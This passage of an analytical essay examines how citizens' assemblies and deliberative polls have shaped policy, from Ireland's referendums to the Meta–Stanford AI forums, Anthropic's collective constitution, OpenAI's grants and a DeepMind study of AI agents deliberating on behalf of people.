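The report went to a special parliamentary committee, which had three months from its first meeting to advise both houses, according to Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th*. In December 2017 the committee recommended repealing the amendment and allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. It did not accept the assembly's proposal to allow abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that were unlikely to be fatal. The government then published an outline of the law it intended to pass, so voters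 knew what would probably follow a vote for change.

On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of Irish voters, on a turnout of 64 per cent, approved an amendment that replaced the old clause with one allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. The new wording was close to the assembly's choice in its third ballot. Politicians had dropped part of the assembly's proposal and chosen the most restrictive of the three time limits its majority had considered.

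Supporters of assemblies often point out that the 64 per cent in the fourth ballot was very close to the 66.4 per cent in the referendum. This is weak evidence that the assembly was representative, because with this many results to choose from, one is likely to be close. The referendum could be seen as a vote on removing a constitutional ban, for which 87 per cent might be a fairer comparison, or on giving parliament the power to legislate, for which the figure was 57 per cent.

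The sample was also small. Even if the roughly 90 voters had been a simple random sample, the 64 per cent result would have had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Laffoy told the committee that the sample was representative "within the confines of what is possible" with 99 people. The final figure could also have matched public opinion by accident, if recruitment had brought in 10 points too many opponents of abortion and the discussions had then won over 10 per cent of the members.

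Even a perfectly representative assembly could have voted differently from the electorate, because its members had spent five weekends on the evidence and most voters had not. The referendum also took place 13 months later, after a national campaign. The Convention's results had been much further from the public's. Its vote on marriage differed from the referendum result by 17 points, and only 27 per cent of voters supported its recommendation on the presidential age.

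The assembly seems to have changed few voters' minds. In an exit poll for RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, about two-thirds of voters said they had heard of it, but about three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote. The Pro Life Campaign's reaction also shows that people can know about an assembly without trusting it. The assembly probably had more influence on politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now debate a detailed proposal written by ordinary citizens.

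### The defeats of March 2024

Ireland's next assembly to lead to a referendum was on gender equality and met in 2020 and 2021. The organisers added a two-stage recruitment check to keep out anyone interviewers had recruited without following the proper procedure.

The assembly wanted to replace a clause about women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. A parliamentary committee drafted similar wording. The government put a weaker text to voters, under which the state would only "strive to support" the care that family members give one another, leaving out care in the wider community. In a separate question, the government proposed to recognise families based on "durable relationships" as well as marriage. The assembly had also wanted to protect families outside marriage, but the government's phrase led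 to disputes about which relationships would count.

Voters rejected both amendments on 8 March 2024, with 67.7 per cent voting against the family amendment and 73.9 per cent against the care amendment. The result shows that an assembly's recommendation cannot carry a referendum by itself. But the government had not used the assembly's wording, so it could not claim the assembly's full support, and the result does not show that voters would have rejected the assembly's own text.

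### What obliges a government to respond

None of the Irish assemblies could force the government to act, but parliament could set the procedure for handling their recommendations in advance. *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026) describes this for the assembly on biodiversity loss, which its author chaired in 2022 and 2023. The assembly's terms of reference sent its recommendations to a cross-party parliamentary committee, which supported all of them. The government's response in 2024 supported all but 10.

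A fixed procedure for handling an assembly's proposals guarantees that people with some independence from the government will consider them, and a published response shows which ones ministers reject. Neither guarantees action, because a government can support a proposal without passing a law or funding it. Responses can also be late. The government had to respond in parliament to each report of the 2016–2018 assembly, but by April 2019 it had responded on only three of the five topics.

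### The Texas electricity companies

Texas's Public Utility Commission required electric companies to consult their customers when planning how to meet future demand. Eight companies chose to do this through deliberative polls, which they held between 1996 and 1998. Advisory committees that included environmental and consumer groups reviewed the briefing materials, and members of the commission attended the events.

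Fishkin reports that the share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent, averaged over the eight polls. These were survey answers, so they do not show how many customers would actually have paid. But the companies added renewable energy and energy-saving programmes to their plans. In 1999 the Texas legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years, and by 2006 the state produced more wind power than any other.

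Fishkin gives the polls some credit for the later wind boom in Texas. They plausibly showed companies and regulators that customers would accept a small extra cost. But Texas also had strong winds, open land and a federal tax credit for wind power, and legislators passed the state's renewable energy target as part of a wider reform of the electricity market. The case is better evidence that the polls influenced the companies' planning than that they caused the boom.

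This case is a useful precedent because the companies did not fully control the consultation. The regulator required it, could see the results, and would review the plans that followed. A company that consults the public voluntarily can ignore the results without having to explain itself to a regulator.

### Taiwan's deliberation on AI and false information

Public bodies have begun to use the same methods for AI. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that ordinary polls give "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals for regulation. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a deliberative poll in Taiwan in March 2024, while Tang was still minister, on using AI to improve "information integrity", the reliability of what people read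 and see online.

The digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers and chose a demographically balanced group from those who responded. The 447 participants met online in small groups to discuss what large platforms should do about false and AI-generated content, including fraudulent advertisements that used the faces of famous people. Proposals included verifying the identity of advertisers and making platforms liable for losses if they failed to do so.

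In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and can make the platforms liable for victims' losses. Tang presents the law as a result of the deliberation. The law's similar content and its passage four months after the deliberation fit that account, but Taiwan had already introduced similar rules for investment advertisements in 2023. The deliberation is more likely to have helped extend that policy than to have originated the idea. It also gave ministers evidence of public support when platforms objected.

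### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked its residents the narrower question of how the county government itself should use AI. Journalists reported in 2025 that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the county council voted 3–1 to try a citizens' assembly, which Americans often call a civic assembly. Its main supporters were Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat.

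Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly. It sent 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses and drew a demographically balanced group from the replies. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, staff also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare.

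Reports differ on the size of the assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* states that 40 residents began work on 2 May 2026, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the number of members as 29. The voting figures fit the smaller number. One proposal failed with 79 per cent of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. If 40 people did start, more than a quarter had left by the end, which would make the group less representative unless those who left were similar to those who stayed.

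Over three weekends, the members heard from academics, AI companies and former Norwegian prime minister Erna Solberg, and acted out scenarios such as an emergency call answered by an AI system. They also learned that the county already used several AI tools, including one that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. KNKX reports that one member looked at the list of tools and asked why the members were there if the county was already using AI.

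No county employees spoke to the assembly. The county executive's office said it had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring and several members would have preferred to have them there. The employees' absence protected members from pressure by officials, but it also meant that the people writing rules for county staff could not ask those staff how they used AI or whether a rule would work.

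The organisers also kept members to the question the council had set. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" of concerns about data centres' environmental effects. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to attach to the final report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, told Sanford (2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*) that the assembly had to focus on the council's question.

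On the last day, members voted anonymously on their phones. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each with at least 80 per cent support. They wanted people, not AI systems, to make final decisions, and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and arrange audits. A proposal to let the county use AI to help employees, but not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79 per cent support and fell short by one vote if 29 people voted.

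A threshold of 80 per cent gives the council proposals that almost all participants could accept, but it favours points people already agree on. Under the same rule, the Irish assembly would have rejected keeping the Eighth Amendment in full but could not have agreed on a replacement. The Snohomish report also lists proposals that received between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support", which limits this problem.

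The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations. The Herald expected it to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of their work five days later. Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that it would be "a disappointment" if councillors simply filed the recommendations away. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a public discussion with Mead and Nehring on 2 November, gives the number of recommendations the assembly had approved but does not mention the council adopting any.

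## How AI companies have used deliberative polls

The Snohomish council agreed in advance to respond to its assembly, but AI companies that consult the public have usually made no such promise. They also help to choose the questions. Meta has held or joined six public consultations of this kind since 2022. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, that Rose knew of no company that had used this model before. The Texas electricity companies had used it, but only because a regulator required them to consult their customers.

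### Why companies consult the public

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the 2023 chatbot forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. Clegg wrote that companies give a model "values" when they choose its data and the principles it uses to check its own answers, and that these values should reflect viewpoints from across society. Whether a chatbot should remember past conversations is one such choice. Memory can improve its answers but requires keeping more personal information, and engineering tests can't settle which matters more. Ordinary user surveys collect impressions from people who may never have thought about this trade-off, whereas participants in a deliberative poll learn about it before they answer.

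Automation makes the format affordable for a company with users in many countries, because a small team can run many rooms at once. Stanford's online platform puts 8 to 12 people in a video call with no human moderator. Participants click a button to join a queue and speak for up to 45 seconds, while the software introduces each topic, prompts quiet members and flags offensive language. The reporter from Democracy Technologies who watched the 2023 forum, however, saw groups sit in silence because many speakers didn't know they could give up their remaining seconds. Some people also kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts.

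These are good reasons for a company to want informed opinions, but they do not show that consultation makes its decisions legitimate. Clegg cited Ireland's constitutional amendments as a precedent, but Irish voters made the final decision on those, whereas Meta alone decides what to do with a forum's results. Lafont's objection that a mini-public cannot speak for people who took no part also applies here, and users cannot vote out a company's executives.

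### From virtual reality to AI agents

At their large forum in December 2022, Meta and Stanford asked participants how much responsibility the owner of a virtual-reality platform has for preventing bullying and harassment. The forum focused on closed virtual spaces, where outsiders cannot see what happens.

The October 2023 forum was about chatbots. According to Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, most participants thought that, as long as the user knew, a chatbot should be able to use a person's past conversations to improve its answers and could behave in a human-like way. Participants were more divided about romance with chatbots. In one room, a participant cited the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, and saw no problem. Another found the idea creepy but thought it might do less harm than prostitution. Before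 the forum, German participants were sceptical of letting informed users do as they liked.

These were opinions about a product that most people had known for less than a year. The condition "as long as users are informed" would also allow a chatbot to remember people without asking their permission. A company could meet it with a notice and leave memory switched on for everyone.

The 2024 forum asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Stanford recruited each country's sample separately and treats the event as five independent polls, averaging 177 participants each. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, adapt to the local culture and respond to emotional cues, and they consistently favoured transparency and user control, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and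 Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as support for "a vision for personalized AI", which the company also wants to build.

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in an industry-wide forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Academics and nonprofit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess them.

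A joint forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product. However, the published findings are general enough for every sponsor to welcome. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". A finding that people want approval for risky actions does not constrain companies until someone decides which actions count as risky.

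### What 319 Americans thought of AI glasses

Meta, which sells AI glasses, also held a forum on them with Stanford in November 2025. The glasses can record and interpret what the wearer sees and hears. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published its report on the 319 American participants in June 2026, and a companion report covers India.

The least popular of three proposals would let the glasses process their surroundings constantly and start recording automatically. Opposition rose from 54.7 per cent before the discussion to 72.7 per cent afterwards, while "don't know" answers fell from 13.3 to 3.9 per cent. Support was already low and fell by only 2.2 points, so on balance most of the rise in opposition came from people who had answered "don't know" or chosen the middle of the scale.

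Participants worried about leaked data and about bystanders who did not want to be recorded, but many made an exception for glasses that help disabled people interpret their surroundings. Support for recording only at the wearer's direction rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. By the end, 46.0 per cent supported and 32.9 per cent opposed a compromise in which the glasses would choose what to record but ask permission first.

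After the discussion, 67.9 per cent of participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms, but 64.5 per cent opposed having no rules for public use. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could favour personal choice within limits. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that Americans "consistently favored individual agency" in public and private settings. It omits both their opposition to having no rules and the rise in opposition to constant capture.

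The share of participants who could define hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, rose from 38.4 to 55.0 per cent. The share who knew what kind of data these models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 per cent. That knowledge would have helped participants judge the forum's question about sharing their data in exchange for better AI, though a person can reasonably object to constant filming without knowing how a model learns.

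A control group answered both surveys, but the report uses it only to check that the two groups were similar beforehand. The 18-point rise is the change among participants, without the controls' change subtracted. This matters because most of the significant changes among American participants in 2023 did not differ significantly from the controls'. However, "don't know" answers in 2023 fell among participants and hardly at all among controls, so discussion probably did help people form a view of the glasses, though how much it increased opposition is uncertain. A fifth of participants agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, but the report does not explain what they had noticed.

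### Why belief in AI's benefits rises

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also compared how many participants in three forums believed that AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share rose during the event in all ten samples.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
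| 2024, agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Learning is one possible explanation, since people who hear about a use for AI that they had not considered may reasonably become more positive. Some may also move from "don't know" to a definite answer, which can raise the share who see a positive impact without making the group more favourable overall. This happened with the glasses that ask permission before recording, where support and opposition both rose and the average rating hardly changed. The comparison of the ten samples omits the share who thought AI had no positive impact, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there.

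Framing could have the same effect. An AI company helped choose the topics, and the briefings described what its kind of product could do. Sanders raised a similar concern about the outlook of the academics who organise deliberative polls. Opposition to constant capture grew at the glasses forum, which shows that the forum did not simply promote the product. But a briefing could still make people more favourable towards AI in general while alerting them to the dangers of one feature.

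Third, answering the same questions twice may change the answers, as it did for the controls in earlier forums. Subtracting the controls' change would remove this effect. To separate learning from framing, organisers could adapt the experiment Sanders proposed by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, perhaps one written by the company and another by its critics.

American opinion became less favourable between the 2023 and 2025 forums, even though the figures rise during a forum weekend. The 2025 participants were less positive after their discussion than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. The two forums had different participants and covered different products, so part of the gap may come from those differences.

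### Who chose the questions and what changed afterwards

Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics of the 2023 forum with Stanford. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024), by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr, examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of "who ultimately has power", and said that even governments limit what a deliberation can consider before they select any experts or participants. Meta responds to such concerns in general terms, saying that it looks for topics with difficult trade-offs and prepares the briefings with Stanford and outside experts to reduce bias.

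Outside experts can make a briefing fair without widening the choices in the survey. All three proposals about recording with AI glasses were written from the wearer's point of view. Participants talked about bystanders, but none of the proposals would have given bystanders the right to refuse to be recorded. Members of a citizens' assembly could have written such a proposal themselves.

Critics have also asked what companies do with the results. Before the 2023 forum, Meta did not commit to acting on the results in any particular way, and some participants did not understand why it was consulting them. Rose called this "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted proof of the company's commitment. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford planned calls to tell past participants what had happened.

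Meta has since said that the 2022 forum played a "direct role" in its decision to offer "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to people who build virtual worlds. This is its most specific claim about a forum's effects, although the tool works in public worlds and the forum had concentrated on closed ones. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits the chatbot forum with guiding user notifications, the company's approach to memory, and a more neutral default style for its AI agents. It also describes "an overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations if users know about it, whereas Broxmeyer had reported a majority.

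These accounts come from Meta, and they do not describe what the product teams had planned before the forum. A company might well have added notifications and memory controls anyway. Better evidence would be a plan that Meta dropped because participants rejected it, or a published list of the results it decided not to follow. Meta's pages on the 2024 forum, the industry-wide forum and the glasses forum mention no product changes. The glasses page says only that product teams "receive briefings" on the findings.

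Meta's smart glasses may provide a test. *When Convenience Meets Surveillance* (Kumar, 2026) recounts a July 2026 Financial Times report that Meta was developing a "super-sensing" prototype that would record sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds. Meta had discussed leaving off the light that tells bystanders the camera is in use. The company says it has not confirmed the feature for release, and Android Authority also describes the plans as unfinished. If the wearer chose to switch the mode on, it would differ from the proposal that 72.7 per cent opposed, in which the glasses make that choice automatically, but it would raise the same worry about bystanders.

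In September, Meta released glasses without a camera and updated older models to make the recording light harder to hide. *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (Kashif, 2026) presents these changes as a response to privacy complaints. The changes fit what forum participants wanted, but lawsuits and press coverage had also put pressure on Meta, and nothing published connects them to the forum.

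### A poll whose agenda came from a law

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on AI regulation, with questions taken from Colorado's AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law's proposals. The law covers software that helps make decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. Participants considered what rights consumers should have and what legal duties companies should have when they develop or use such systems.

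An elected legislature had already put these proposals on the public agenda, so no company could keep an unwelcome one out of the discussion. Participants could consider obligations on companies as well as product design. The lab still had to select and word the questions, but anyone can compare them with the text of the law. The results could also help legislators, who GovTech reports had delayed enforcement until 30 June 2026 while a state working group prepared changes.

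The Colorado sample is too small to measure the state's opinion precisely. Even if its 52 members had been a simple random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 14 points. However, the lab recruited control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, which allow an adjustment to the results that the glasses report did not make.

### Anthropic's public constitution and OpenAI's grants

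Other AI companies have borrowed parts of the mini-public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained an experimental model on it. The company called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

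These participants had more control over the agenda than Meta's because they could write their own rules, but they had less opportunity to reconsider their views. They received no balanced briefing, questioned no experts and voted on statements without discussing them, so the resulting constitution recorded opinions they already held. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

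In 2023 OpenAI paid outside teams to experiment with ways of gathering democratic input on how AI should behave, offering ten grants of $100,000 each. Its call for applications described the work as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. The teams used different methods with different groups, so the programme had no overall representative sample or common before-and-after survey. OpenAI did not commit to following the results.

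OpenAI then formed a team to continue the work. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, and it revised some of its published rules for model behaviour where their judgments differed from the rules. Participants again did not discuss the answers with one another. But OpenAI published the changes, which gives outsiders more to check than a statement that a forum "informed" its strategy.

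### Agents that deliberate for people

Google DeepMind has tested whether people need to attend the discussion at all. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported an experiment with 746 Americans. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, in random order and on different topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
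- With a "pluralistic agent", an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy itself, also taking account of interviews with four invented people.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants preferred the agent to the single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. They rated direct discussion and the representative agent about equally fair.

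Participants in the direct discussion talked with AI speakers, so the experiment did not compare agents with a mini-public. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, opinion split evenly between joining one and sending an agent. Participants had not tried a discussion with other people, and some had found it hard to keep up with the AI speakers.

Having agents represent people also creates a new source of unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if the client told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. The agent's underlying model also affected its influence. Organisers could limit message length and give everyone the same model, much as Stanford's platform limits speaking time. A harder problem is that a deliberative poll is meant to find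 out what people think after they have discussed opposing arguments, but an agent argues from an interview its client gave before the discussion. The client is not there to answer those arguments or be persuaded by them.
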